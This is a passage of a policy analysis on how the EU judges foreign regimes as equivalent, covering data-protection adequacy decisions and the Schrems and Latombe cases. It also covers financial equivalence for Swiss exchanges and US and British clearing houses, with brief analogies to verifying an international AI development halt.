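The British campaign group Open Rights Group (2026) is more critical. It objects that British law no longer refers to a separate right to data protection, but only to rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Commission answers that the Convention's right to private life includes the protection of personal data. The group also sees a "severe downward trajectory" in the regulator's performance and doubts that the planned reviews will catch important changes in the law.

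The criticism of the regulator could be more serious, because British enforcement may have weakened even where the rules remain the same. The Board praised the regulator for publishing enforcement statistics, so the Commission could use figures on fines, orders and complaints as a baseline for later years. The renewed decision runs for six years. The Commission and representatives of the Board will review it after four, according to EU Reporter's version of the announcement, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025).

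An ordinary adequacy decision continues until the Commission or a court ends it, while the British one expires unless the Commission renews it. To renew it, the Commission has to examine the country again and defend its conclusion. But the short extension in 2025 shows that the deadline can move when missing it would be inconvenient, as American deadlines for protecting marine mammals did for years. The Commission had a good reason in this case, because the British Parliament was still changing the law that the Commission would have assessed.

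### Brazil and the current list

The EU's adequacy decision for Brazil is dated 26 January 2026. Brazil's general data protection law resembles the GDPR, and Brazil recognised the EU in return. Each side made its own finding that the other's rules were comparable, without adopting a common set of rules. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the two decisions together cover 670 million consumers. It also points out that Britain does not recognise Brazil, so two certifying authorities with similar laws can recognise different countries.

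In an opinion it lists under 4 November 2025, the EDPB found Brazilian law closely aligned with the EU's, but asked the Commission for more detail on companies' use of trade secrecy to limit what they tell people, and on data transfers from Brazil to other countries. State access to data needed particular care because Brazil's privacy law does not fully apply to national security and criminal investigations, so the Commission also had to rely on Brazil's constitution, court rulings and other statutes.

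CNPD, Luxembourg's privacy regulator, listed fifteen recognised countries and territories before the Brazilian decision. Brazil brings the total to sixteen, plus the European Patent Organisation, which the Commission recognised in July 2025.

| First recognised | Who has a decision in force | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012, under the law before the GDPR | Andorra, Argentina, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Israel, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland, Uruguay | In Canada, only recipients subject to its federal law on commercial data |
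| 2019 | Japan | Private-sector recipients |
| 2021 | South Korea, United Kingdom | The British decision expires in 2031 |
| 2023 | United States, under its current arrangement | Only companies that have certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework |
| 2025 | European Patent Organisation | Covers an organisation, not a country |
| 2026 | Brazil | Some processing for security and criminal justice falls outside the decision |

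Kenya may be the next country to receive an adequacy decision. According to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal*, Kenya and the EU finished technical talks in November 2026 after two years. Both still have to adopt their decisions formally. Kenya would be the first African country with such an arrangement.

### What adequacy changes abroad

An adequacy decision allows trade that data-transfer contracts had made too expensive, and it saves existing exporters money on those contracts. The number of people it covers doesn't measure how much trade it creates, because many of the 670 million consumers in Brazil and the EU would have had their data sent abroad under contracts anyway.

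Economists can estimate the first part with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance. They then check whether trade rises after recognition. But the EU tends to recognise close trading partners with similar laws, whose digital trade might have grown faster anyway, so a simple comparison between recognised countries and all others would probably exaggerate the effect.

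The influence on foreign law is easier to see. Since the EU recognised its data protection as adequate, South Korea has added a general right to withdraw consent and a right to refuse important automated decisions or have them explained. It has also strengthened its privacy regulator's powers. The EDPB welcomed these changes in its November 2026 statement on the first review of the EU's adequacy decision for South Korea.

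Britain had intended to move away from EU privacy law, according to the Board, but made only limited changes. The fear of losing adequacy is a plausible reason, because British companies would have needed contracts for data transfers that had been unrestricted. But many of them also have to obey the GDPR directly when they serve customers in the EU, which gave them another reason to prefer similar rules at home. Korea may have wanted better privacy protection for its own citizens anyway. Neither case shows how much of the reform was due to the EU.

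A government that hopes for an adequacy decision may model its law on the GDPR years earlier, so a study that covers only changes after the decision would miss part of the EU's influence.

### Unequal treatment and the lack of withdrawals

The list of adequate countries is hard to explain by the quality of their laws alone. Five of the sixteen are Andorra and four groups of small European islands, which together have fewer than half a million people. No African country has a decision yet. Even a government with a good law has no right to an assessment, so it may wait for years while the Commission negotiates with another country.

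In 2017 the Commission said that it would choose which countries to assess by considering their trade with the EU, the size of the data flows, their role as regional models for privacy, and their political relationship with the EU. These are sensible criteria when few officials are available to do the assessments. They also mean that a country missing from the list of adequate countries may never have been assessed, so its absence is weak evidence about the quality of its privacy law.

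The conditions differ too. The EU's decision on Britain has an expiry date, although British law began as a near-copy of the EU's, while decisions made long before the GDPR have none. The Commission says it added the date because Britain had announced plans to change its law. That justified an expiry date in 2021, but any country can change its law or stop enforcing it, so it would be fairer to put an expiry date on every decision.

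The EU also treats foreign countries and its own members unequally on surveillance. It examines foreign intelligence agencies, but the Commission has no comparable power over French or German agencies because the EU treaties leave national security largely to the member states. A foreign government could reasonably ask whether every member state would pass the test the EU applies to outsiders.

The Commission has never withdrawn an adequacy decision on its own initiative. The EU's Court of Justice annulled two earlier decisions on the United States, which the Commission had defended. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission finds that EU personal data flows can continue* reports that the Commission reviewed its eleven oldest decisions in January 2024 and kept all of them. Some were more than twenty years old.

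According to the Commission, the countries had brought their laws closer to the EU's in the meantime. Israel, for example, had introduced special protection for data from Europe in 2023. If talks persuade a country to fix its law, withdrawing the adequacy decision is unnecessary and would only harm the companies that rely on it. This is a good argument, and Article 45 requires the Commission to seek a remedy through consultation.

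But a regulator that never withdrew approval, however bad the evidence, would also have renewed every decision. To tell whether the Commission is that kind of regulator, outsiders would need to see what problems it found in each country and how they were fixed. The EDPB (2024) noted that the 2024 report and its supporting document did not fully describe each country's laws and practices. The Commission may have been right to renew all eleven decisions, but it did not publish enough for others to repeat its assessment.

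## How courts have reviewed adequacy decisions

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has annulled two adequacy decisions that had let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. A third decision on the United States survived a challenge in September 2025, and an appeal is now before the CJEU. All three cases were mainly about what American intelligence agencies may do with the data after it arrives.

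| | Safe Harbour | Privacy Shield | Data Privacy Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2000 to October 2015 | August 2016 to July 2020 | Since July 2023 |
| American assurances about surveillance | Almost none | Letters from senior officials, and an ombudsperson in the State Department | A presidential order limiting surveillance, and a Data Protection Review Court |
| Challenger | Maximillian Schrems | Maximillian Schrems | Philippe Latombe |
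| Outcome | Annulled in Schrems I | Annulled in Schrems II | Upheld by the General Court, with an appeal pending |

### Safe Harbour and the meaning of "essentially equivalent"

Under Safe Harbour, American companies publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against those that broke their promise. The principles did not bind the American government, and companies could depart from them when national security required it.

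In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's access to data held by American internet companies. Schrems, an Austrian law student, then asked Ireland's privacy regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to its American parent. The regulator refused because, according to EU Law Radar, he considered himself legally bound by the Commission's finding that the United States protected data adequately. Schrems sued, and in 2014 the Irish High Court asked the CJEU whether the regulator was bound by that finding.

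Azoulai (2016), in *Institutionalizing personal data protection in times of institutional distrust*, notes that the main rule on transfers in the privacy law of the time did not specify who could make a binding assessment of a foreign country. In *Schrems* (2015), known as Schrems I, the CJEU held that a national regulator must examine a complaint even if the Commission has approved the country, but that only the CJEU can annul the approval. A regulator or complainant with serious doubts about the approval must therefore bring the matter before a national court, which can refer it to the CJEU.

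The law did not define an "adequate" level of protection, so the court also had to decide what it meant. It held that the foreign country must ensure, through its own law or its international commitments, protection "essentially equivalent" to what the EU guarantees. As with comparable effectiveness in the shrimp rulings, the country may use different means from the EU's, but they must work in practice.

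This definition requires the Commission to examine both the content of the foreign rules and the practice meant to secure compliance. The Commission must also check periodically that its finding is still justified, and immediately if evidence gives it reason to doubt this. The CJEU added that judges should review the Commission's assessment strictly, because the data of so many people is at stake.

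The Commission had not done this work for Safe Harbour. It had assessed the principles that companies promised to follow, but, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, it had never stated that the United States "in fact 'ensures'" adequate protection. The CJEU could therefore annul the decision without examining the principles. Like the American ruling on New Zealand's dolphins, the judgment was partly about an inadequate assessment. But the court also held that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of people's messages violates the essence of the right to privacy, so a more thorough assessment alone would not have saved the arrangement.

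### Privacy Shield and the letters from Washington

Privacy Shield took effect on 1 August 2016, according to *Reality and Illusion in EU Data Transfer Regulation Post Schrems*. This time the Commission examined American surveillance law and asked for written assurances. Senior American officials described the limits on surveillance in letters, which the Commission attached to its decision. The State Department also promised an ombudsperson, a senior official to look into Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

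Schrems renewed his complaint, now against Facebook's use of standard contractual clauses, and the case again reached the CJEU through the Irish courts. In Schrems II, the CJEU (2020) invalidated Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020.

The CJEU first objected to the surveillance itself. EU law allows a government to interfere with privacy only as far as is strictly necessary, and the law that permits the interference must define its limits. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies. A special court approves the surveillance programmes but does not decide whether each target is justified. A presidential order governs surveillance outside the United States, including the tapping of undersea cables. The CJEU found that neither Section 702 nor the order limited surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and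 that Europeans could not enforce their rights against the agencies in an American court.

The ombudsperson did not make up for this, because the official reported to the Secretary of State, had no particular protection against dismissal, and could not make decisions that bound the intelligence agencies.

The CJEU found the assurances in American officials' letters insufficient without accusing the officials of lying, because an official who intends to keep a promise may later be unable to make the agencies keep it. After Schrems II, a government that wanted recognition had to show that someone independent could find out what its agencies were doing and order them to stop.

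### The Data Privacy Framework

President Biden tried to meet these requirements with Executive Order 14086, which he signed in October 2022. Under the order, agencies may collect data in bulk only for an approved intelligence priority that they could not reasonably pursue by collecting data on particular targets. The order and a regulation issued by the Attorney General also created a way to complain:

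1. A European complains through the privacy regulator at home.
2. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the US Director of National Intelligence, investigates.
3. The complainant can ask the Data Protection Review Court, a body inside the Justice Department, to review the officer's decision. Its rulings bind the agencies.

The Attorney General appoints the judges of this court after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small federal agency that checks whether surveillance respects people's rights. The Attorney General may dismiss a judge only for a valid reason.

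The Commission approved the arrangement on 10 July 2023, although the European Parliament had advised against it. Two months later Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of France's privacy regulator, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He sued in a personal capacity, as a user of online services. Suing there let him avoid the long route through a regulator and a national court, but he had to show that the decision affected him directly enough for him to sue. The judges did not decide whether it had, and dismissed the case on its merits on 3 September 2025 (Lewis Silkin, *Transatlantic trouble*, 2025). Parties can appeal the General Court's rulings to the CJEU on points of law.

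Latombe argued that the Data Protection Review Court depended on the executive, but the General Court disagreed, according to the CJEU's digest of the judgment. It found that the Civil Liberties Protection Officer's independence didn't matter because the review court's judges can overturn the officer's decisions. The Attorney General must follow set criteria in appointing those judges and needs a valid reason to dismiss them. Neither the Attorney General nor the intelligence agencies may interfere improperly in their work. The General Court also accepted that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is independent, even though the board sits within the executive.

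Latombe also objected that Congress had not created the review court, whereas the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a tribunal "established by law". The General Court held that the content of the safeguards mattered more than the form of the text that contained them. This follows from a test that requires equivalent protection, not identical institutions. It is less convincing on the review court's independence, because a president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress. The General Court responded to that danger by noting that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend its decision if the law changes. The ruling therefore relies heavily on the Commission, which has never withdrawn an adequacy decision.

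Latombe wanted bulk collection to require advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. The General Court read Schrems II as requiring, at a minimum, judicial review afterwards, and held that the Data Protection Review Court provides it. It also considered *Big Brother Watch*, a 2021 judgment on British mass surveillance. There, the European Court of Human Rights had listed advance approval by an independent authority among the necessary safeguards, but had also reasoned that safeguards matter more as agencies move from intercepting messages to searching and reading them. The General Court concluded that interception needs fewer safeguards than the later stages, and that other American checks, including the PCLOB, the agencies' inspectors general and committees of Congress, could compensate for the missing approval.

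Review after the fact protects people only if somebody asks for it. Scott (2026), in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, reports that the review court had received just two complaints by May 2026. Few people know when an agency has collected their messages, so the low number may not mean that Europeans have little to complain about. Even people who complain don't find out whether their messages were collected, because the executive order allows the court to tell them only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy. On this evidence, nobody outside the American government can tell how well the review works.

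The General Court also rejected complaints about automated decisions and data security. It found, for example, that American laws on credit, housing and employment gave enough protection against fully automated decisions.

Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, suspects that the judges softened the test by requiring "substantially" rather than "essentially" equivalent protection. The wording proves little, because, as a reader pointed out in a comment on her article, the French text of Schrems I already used *substantiellement* where the English text has "essentially". Her broader point that the judges softened the test is stronger. According to Skadden (2025), a law firm, the General Court gave significant weight to the Commission's own assessment of American law, which is hard to reconcile with the strict review required by Schrems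 I.

### The appeal

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- The General Court misjudged the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, distorted the evidence and gave insufficient reasons.
- It was wrong to disregard the form of the text that created the review court. A tribunal "established by law" needs a law.
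- It was wrong to accept bulk collection without advance approval, and misread Schrems II, the CJEU's rulings on data retention and *Big Brother Watch*.
- It contradicted itself in accepting that the president may secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies collect data in bulk.

The last ground raises a problem for anyone assessing a foreign law from its published text. If the president can add purposes in secret, the Commission may be unable to determine the current limits.

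Scott reported in May 2026 that the CJEU would hear arguments no earlier than the end of the year. As of 19 November 2026, Latombe was still waiting for a ruling, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

### American oversight since 2023

The American institutions in the Commission's decision have changed considerably since it was adopted. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025; Satish, *Third Time's the Charm*, 2026). Satish notes that this disrupted the board's annual review of how the United States handles Europeans' complaints.

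Two of the dismissed members sued. A judge reinstated them in May 2025, which would have restored the quorum, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling on 1 July. The US government then argued that Congress had given board members no protection from removal (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)). It had previously stressed the board's independence to European courts and negotiators, according to a brief summarised by the Cross-Border Data Forum. Weeks after the government made its argument in Washington, the General Court upheld the adequacy decision and called the board independent.

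A US Supreme Court ruling has also made part of the adequacy decision's description of American law out of date. The decision says the president can remove the FTC's five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but on 29 June 2026 the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove them without such a reason. Talus (2026), the chair of the EU's data protection board, reminded the European Commission in a letter titled *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* that an independent regulator is a key element of adequacy, and asked it to assess the ruling's consequences.

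US and EU officials have played down the ruling. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, expects no practical effect because the FTC keeps its power to enforce companies' promises. He added that most complaints end before they reach the agency. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and stressed that it mostly concerns companies, not government surveillance.

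Greenstein answers a different objection from Talus's, because the FTC could keep all its powers and still lose its independence. A president who wanted to shield a company could now dismiss commissioners who acted against it. Klingvall's distinction is more useful, because the FTC never supervised the intelligence agencies. But Article 45 calls for an independent regulator even where that regulator supervises only companies.

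Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) suggests that the president could repair the framework by promising in an executive order not to interfere with the FTC's work on European data, as Biden did for the Data Protection Review Court. The FTC's independence would then depend on an executive order, as the court's does, and would be just as fragile. The dismissed PCLOB members claim that Trump has already violated Biden's order by removing them, though he had not revoked it by May 2026.

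### Whether judges can consider later events

None of this helped Latombe in the General Court. The judges assessed the American system as it stood in July 2023, although parts of it had stopped working by the time they ruled. They confirmed only that the United States ensured adequate protection "on the date of adoption" of the Commission's decision, according to a press release that IDPC republished as *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025).

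Allioui considers this a departure from earlier case law, and the CJEU did say in Schrems I that judges must consider events after the Commission's decision. A difference in procedure may explain much of the conflict. When someone sues directly to annul an EU decision, judges normally assess it on the facts when it was adopted. Training notes from EIPA, an institute that teaches public officials, cite a 2024 staff case in which the General Court applied the same rule. Schrems I reached the CJEU from a national court, which needed to know whether the Commission's decision was still valid.

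If that explanation is right, Latombe's faster route had a drawback, because his appeal can correct errors of law but is badly suited to showing that American oversight has since weakened. A case that came through a national court would let the CJEU consider the newer facts. Schrems is preparing a new case that relies on *Trump v. Slaughter*, but he had not filed it by November 2026.

Because of the delay, even if the Commission wins and the CJEU dismisses Latombe's appeal, the court may have decided only that the United States deserved recognition in 2023. The Commission would still have to decide whether the country deserves recognition now.

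### What written assurances reveal about secret conduct

Safe Harbour had been in force for almost thirteen years when Snowden leaked his documents. The Commission's monitoring had not uncovered the surveillance programmes he revealed, and could hardly have done so, because they were classified. After the leaks, the Commission recommended changes to Safe Harbour but left it in force for nearly two more years, until the CJEU annulled it.

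In both Schrems cases, the judges worked from published law, documents and findings by the Irish court, and did not investigate the US intelligence agencies. They considered whether the law limited the agencies and whether anyone could enforce those limits. An agency that secretly broke a strict law would look better in such a review than one that obeyed a loose law. The test is still sensible, because oversight is the part of a secret system that outsiders can study, but like inspecting shrimp nets in port, it gives only indirect evidence of what happens in practice.

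How much an official letter adds depends on whether a government that broke its promises would sign the same letter. Take an invented example in which an assessor thinks it 80 percent likely that an agency obeys the law. An obedient agency's government always signs, and a disobedient one's signs 95 percent of the time:

chance that the agency obeys, given the letter = 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 81 percent

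The letter barely changes the assessor's confidence. If an independent reviewer with access to the secrets would expose a disobedient agency half the time, and the reviewer reports no violations, the assessor's confidence rises to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50), or about 89 percent. The same report would raise confidence less if the government could dismiss the reviewer for reporting a violation, which is why the judges spent so much time on the rules for dismissal.

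Letters still have some use because they publicly commit a government to an interpretation of its own law, and an official who signs a false one risks embarrassment if a leak exposes it. But the PCLOB's history shows that a new administration can openly abandon its predecessor's position. The Commission could at least follow that change in American court filings and newspapers, but a state relying on a closed rival's promise to halt AI development might not have such sources.

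### The only real check, or a double standard

The Commission's record lends support to the view that judges are the only real check on adequacy decisions. Under strong economic pressure to keep data flowing, it has found the United States adequate three times, and the CJEU has rejected two of those findings. Each defeat also gave the Commission leverage in negotiations with Washington, which would probably not have created the Data Protection Review Court without Schrems II. That court can issue binding rulings, which the ombudsperson could not. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), from noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, understates this change when it dismisses the current framework as largely a copy of the earlier ones.

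Judicial review is a slow check, though. For about nineteen of the twenty years between 2000 and 2020, companies sent Europeans' data to the United States under decisions that the CJEU later declared invalid. Review also depended heavily on one determined litigant and, in the first case, on a leak.

The opposing view is that the judges hold other countries to a standard that European states don't apply to themselves. The Commission can't examine member states' intelligence agencies as it does American ones, and Allioui observes that member states struggle to comply with the CJEU's requirements on personal data. As in the salmon dispute, an American official could fairly ask why the benchmark is the protection EU law requires rather than the protection Europeans actually receive.

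This is a serious objection to the EU's position as a whole, but less so to the CJEU's, because the court has also ruled against member states where it has jurisdiction. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it limited what data French and Belgian law could require telecoms companies to store for the security services. Lowering the standard for foreign countries would also not help Europeans whose own governments fall short of it.

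In Latombe's case the double standard may even have favoured the United States. The General Court accepted bulk interception without the independent advance approval that the European Court of Human Rights had expected of Britain. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) reports a similar complaint from privacy groups, who contrast the ruling with the CJEU's strict judgments on the independence of Polish judges. The CJEU would probably have been much less patient with a Polish court set up by ministerial order inside the justice ministry.

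### What sudden invalidation costs

When the CJEU annulled Privacy Shield, it refused to allow a transition period because the GDPR already permits some transfers without an adequacy decision, such as those needed to carry out a contract with the person concerned. A hotel booking could therefore go ahead, but a company that routinely stored its customer records in America needed another legal basis at once. Companies had no adequacy decision to rely on for transfers to America for about ten months after the court annulled Safe Harbour, and for almost three years after it annulled Privacy Shield.

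Duball reports that the US Commerce Department counted more than 3,700 organisations in the current framework in November 2026. Allioui put the number at more than 2,800 in October 2025, so companies seem to have kept joining despite the litigation. These figures omit the European companies that send data to the American participants and would also have to change their arrangements.

The $9.8 trillion figure that American officials often cite for the transatlantic economic relationship overstates the cost of invalidation, because it covers far more than trade that depends on the framework, and much of the data would still flow under other rules. Lewis Silkin notes that many companies have already written standard contractual clauses into their agreements as a fallback. These companies would at first face mostly legal work, while a small company without a fallback would have more to do.

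How well the fallback worked would depend on why the framework failed. If the CJEU objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, contracts could replace much of the missing protection, because European regulators can act against the exporter. If it objected to the Data Protection Review Court or to bulk collection, the contracts would be vulnerable too, since the American recipient would be subject to the same surveillance. For example, Facebook's parent company, Meta, continued to send data to the United States under standard clauses after Schrems II, and in May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined it €1.2 billion for those transfers.

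Claims for damages could add to the cost. In *Bindl v Commission*, decided in January 2025, the General Court ordered the Commission to pay a German man €400 because one of its websites had passed his IP address to Meta in the United States. Satish expects the ruling to encourage class actions if the framework is struck down. At the same rate, a claim by a million people would be worth €400 million. But the transfer in *Bindl* took place in 2022, when no adequacy decision covered the United States. The case is therefore more relevant to companies that keep transferring data after an annulment than to those that relied on a decision while it was in force.

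Even Schrems has asked for an "orderly" end to the current framework. The Commission could arrange this more easily than the CJEU, by announcing an end date and giving companies time to move their data or change their contracts. But it would first have to conclude that the United States no longer qualifies, and in November 2026 Klingvall said the Commission would continue to defend the system.

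## How political bargaining enters equivalence decisions in finance

The European Commission also judges whether other countries' financial rules are equivalent to the EU's. De Houwer and De Smet (2025) explain in *The European Commission's Equivalence Decisions for Third-Country Central Counterparties* that the Commission need not recognise a country that meets the legal conditions, and that it can withdraw recognition at its own discretion. The Commission can therefore use recognition to bargain over other matters.

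### What recognition permits

The European Commission recognises a country's rules for one purpose at a time. For example, one decision on American derivatives rules covers only some requirements of a single article of EU law (European Commission, 2023).

Recognition matters for stock exchanges because of the EU's share trading duty. If a share trades regularly in the EU, investment firms there must trade it on an EU venue or on a foreign exchange that the Commission has recognised. A broker in Frankfurt may therefore be unable to buy Nestlé shares in Zurich unless the Commission has approved Swiss rules.

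A clearing house stands between the two sides of a derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. If one side fails, the clearing house still pays the other. Before a foreign clearing house can serve EU firms, the Commission must find that its home country has equivalent binding rules, effective supervision and an equivalent system for recognising foreign clearing houses. National officials vote on the draft decision. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, then decides whether to recognise the individual clearing house.

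Most recognised clearing houses follow only their home rules. Those that matter most to the EU's financial stability must also let ESMA into their premises and comply with EU rules, though ESMA can accept compliance with a comparable home rule instead.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American derivatives regulator, offers a narrower arrangement called substituted compliance. A foreign clearing house that serves American customers must still register with the CFTC, but it can satisfy certain American rules by obeying the matching rules at home. In its *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (Federal Register, 2016), the CFTC accepted European rules on financial resources, risk management, settlement and defaults, but still required European clearing houses to follow American rules on keeping customers' money separate.

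### Comparing outcomes and comparing rules

The CFTC compares foreign rules one requirement at a time. It considers how comprehensive each requirement is, what it aims to achieve, and how well the foreign regulator can supervise and enforce it. The European Commission says it compares the outcomes of whole systems, but De Houwer and De Smet found that it demands nearly identical rules on the financial safety of clearing houses.

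Outcomes are hard to compare because rules interact. A clearing house collects margin, which is collateral to cover price changes while it closes a failed member's positions. As an invented example, suppose that one regulator requires margin for one day of price changes on each client's position separately. Another requires margin for two days, but lets a broker offset its clients' opposite positions. If price changes on successive days are independent, two days require about 1.41 times as much margin as one. Suppose that one client has bought 100 contracts, another has sold 80, and one day's margin is €1 per contract:

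one day, each client separately = (100 + 80) × €1 = €180

two days, after offsetting = (100 − 80) × €1.41 ≈ €28

An official who compared only the number of days would think the two-day rule stricter, although here it collects less than a sixth as much as the one-day rule. If both clients had bought, the two-day rule would collect about €250 and the one-day rule would still collect €180. To tell which system protects better in practice, officials need data on clients' positions.

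### The EU–US clearing dispute

The Commission and the CFTC argued for more than three years about such differences. According to a CFTC statement, they "held each other's regulatory text up to the ceiling light" to see whether the words matched. An EU requirement to clear some derivatives was due to take effect in June 2016, and European firms could use American clearing houses to meet it only if ESMA recognised them.

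The two sides announced a settlement that February, in the CFTC's *Common approach for transatlantic CCPs* (2016). American clearing houses that wanted EU recognition had to adopt three internal rules:

- They would collect two days' margin on members' own positions in exchange-traded derivatives.
- They would limit how far their margin models amplified booms and crises.
- They would hold enough resources to survive the failure of the two members to which they were most exposed.

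The United States did not have to change its law, because the CFTC approves and enforces clearing houses' internal rules. For clients' margin, ESMA was considering letting European clearing houses follow a standard similar to the American one. The Commission adopted its decision on 15 March, and *Statement of CFTC Chairman Timothy Massad regarding Substituted Compliance Determination* (Massad, 2016) announced the CFTC's unanimous decision a day later.

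The two sides certainly bargained, but mostly over the rules they were supposed to compare. The exemption of American farm contracts traded and cleared within the United States from the conditions is harder to classify. These contracts were exempt partly because they had few links to the rest of the financial system and partly because they mattered to American farmers, and only the first reason suggests that looser rules would be safe.

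### Switzerland's one-year recognition

On 21 December 2017 the European Commission recognised Switzerland's two stock exchanges, SIX Swiss Exchange and BX Swiss, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441*. It checked Swiss law against four conditions and found that Switzerland met them all: effective supervision, clear rules for admitting securities to trading, regular disclosure by the companies that issue them, and measures against insider dealing and market manipulation.

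The recognition would nevertheless expire at the end of 2018. The European Commission (2017) said openly that it would extend the recognition only if there was "sufficient progress on a common institutional framework", a planned treaty covering Switzerland's agreements on access to the EU's single market. Maurice reported in *EU angers Switzerland over stock market access* that every member state except the United Kingdom supported the decision.

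*Last-Minute Christmas Gift With a Catch*, from the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus, reports that a draft leaked in November had contained neither the time limit nor the link to the treaty. The Commission set no such limit in its decisions for the United States, Australia and Hong Kong. According to the National Law Review, it explained the difference by saying that far more Swiss shares traded in the EU and that the Swiss and EU economies had closer ties. Heavier trading in Swiss shares is a good reason to watch Swiss exchanges more closely, but it doesn't explain why their recognition should depend on a treaty about other matters.

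In December 2018 the European Commission extended the recognition by six months in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018). Its assessment of Swiss law repeated the earlier one almost word for word, and Switzerland again met all four conditions. But the treaty negotiators had since agreed a full draft, and the Swiss government had begun domestic consultations that would last until spring 2019.

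The Commission let the recognition lapse on 30 June 2019. Because the decision had an expiry date, the Commission could end recognition without finding fault with Swiss rules or showing that anything had changed. The expiry date on Britain's data protection decision, by contrast, forced a fresh assessment.

### Switzerland's countermeasure

Switzerland had prepared for this by requiring foreign venues, from January 2019, to get Swiss permission to trade the shares of Swiss companies. From 1 July, it refused EU venues that permission. The EU's trading duty covered only shares that traded in the EU, so it stopped applying to Swiss shares once they were kept off EU venues. SIF's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025), from the Swiss finance ministry, confirms that EU firms could keep trading the shares in Switzerland.

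The countermeasure pushed trading in Swiss shares from EU venues to Switzerland, where the shares already traded most heavily. Any increase in Swiss trading volumes would be poor evidence that losing recognition was harmless, because Switzerland had barred the competing venues. The measure also effectively stopped Swiss companies from listing their shares in the EU, as Mondaq's *Switzerland again allows dual listings in the EU* describes, and complicated their offers to buy EU companies in exchange for shares.

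Switzerland applied the same ban to British venues after Brexit but lifted it in February 2021, when Britain recognised Swiss exchange rules. Britain had largely copied the EU's financial law, so it applied much the same test to much the same Swiss system. Its different decision is further evidence that Swiss rules were not the obstacle to EU recognition, though Britain also had a commercial reason to want the trade back.

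The EU later revised the law behind its trading duty. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025) explains that Switzerland no longer needed its countermeasure against the EU. Switzerland ended the countermeasure on 1 May 2025. The day before, the Swiss government was still seeking the recognition it had lost almost six years earlier.

### British clearing houses after Brexit

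The EU could do without recognising Swiss exchanges, but it depended heavily on British clearing houses. At the end of 2019, one of them handled more than 90 percent of centrally cleared euro interest rate derivatives traded outside exchanges. If British clearing houses had lost recognition when Britain left the single market, EU firms could no longer have used them to meet the EU's clearing duty.

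*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/1308* (2020) recognised British rules for 18 months from January 2021, openly citing the danger to the EU's own financial stability. The European Commission wanted to give EU firms time to reduce their dependence and EU clearing houses time to expand.

Most of the assessment was easy, because Britain had copied the relevant EU law and the Bank of England still supervised the clearing houses. The doubtful part was Britain's system for recognising foreign clearing houses. A temporary British regime had suspended parts of the copied law and given the Bank wide discretion to withdraw recognition. The Commission acknowledged that this created legal uncertainty but concluded, without explaining why, that the condition "can be considered as fulfilled at this point in time". Its objection to the Bank's discretion was also awkward, because the Commission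 had kept the power to revoke its own decision at any time.

The European Commission extended the recognition to June 2025 and then, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025), to June 2028, repeating its sentence about the doubtful condition almost unchanged. At the end of 2023, one British clearing house still had more than 90 percent of the euro market. Since June 2025 the EU has required the firms concerned to clear some trades at EU clearing houses, but until they can move much more of their business there, a threat to end British recognition will not be very credible.

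The next renewal may also be harder to justify on the law alone. Britain published the policy paper *Updating the UK's regulatory framework for central counterparties* in July 2025, so by 2028 its rules may no longer be close copies of the EU's.

### Two opposite errors

Political pressure can lead a certifying state to refuse a comparable system to gain leverage, as happened to Switzerland. It can also lead the state to approve a doubtful system because refusal would do too much harm. British clearing is a mild example of such an approval, because only one of the three conditions was in doubt. The Commission was under similar pressure to keep data flowing to the United States.

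A state judging a rival's AI halt might reject a comparable halt to win trade concessions, or overlook signs of cheating because it didn't want to restart the race.

### Whether discretion is legitimate

Defenders of discretion can argue that market access is a benefit the EU may grant on its own terms, especially since Europeans would bear much of the loss if a foreign clearing house failed. The Commission said in 2017 that it could consider a country's wider policy priorities. Pressure can also improve foreign rules. Switzerland revised its clearing rules in 2013 partly to match the EU's, and American clearing houses accepted stricter conditions in 2016.

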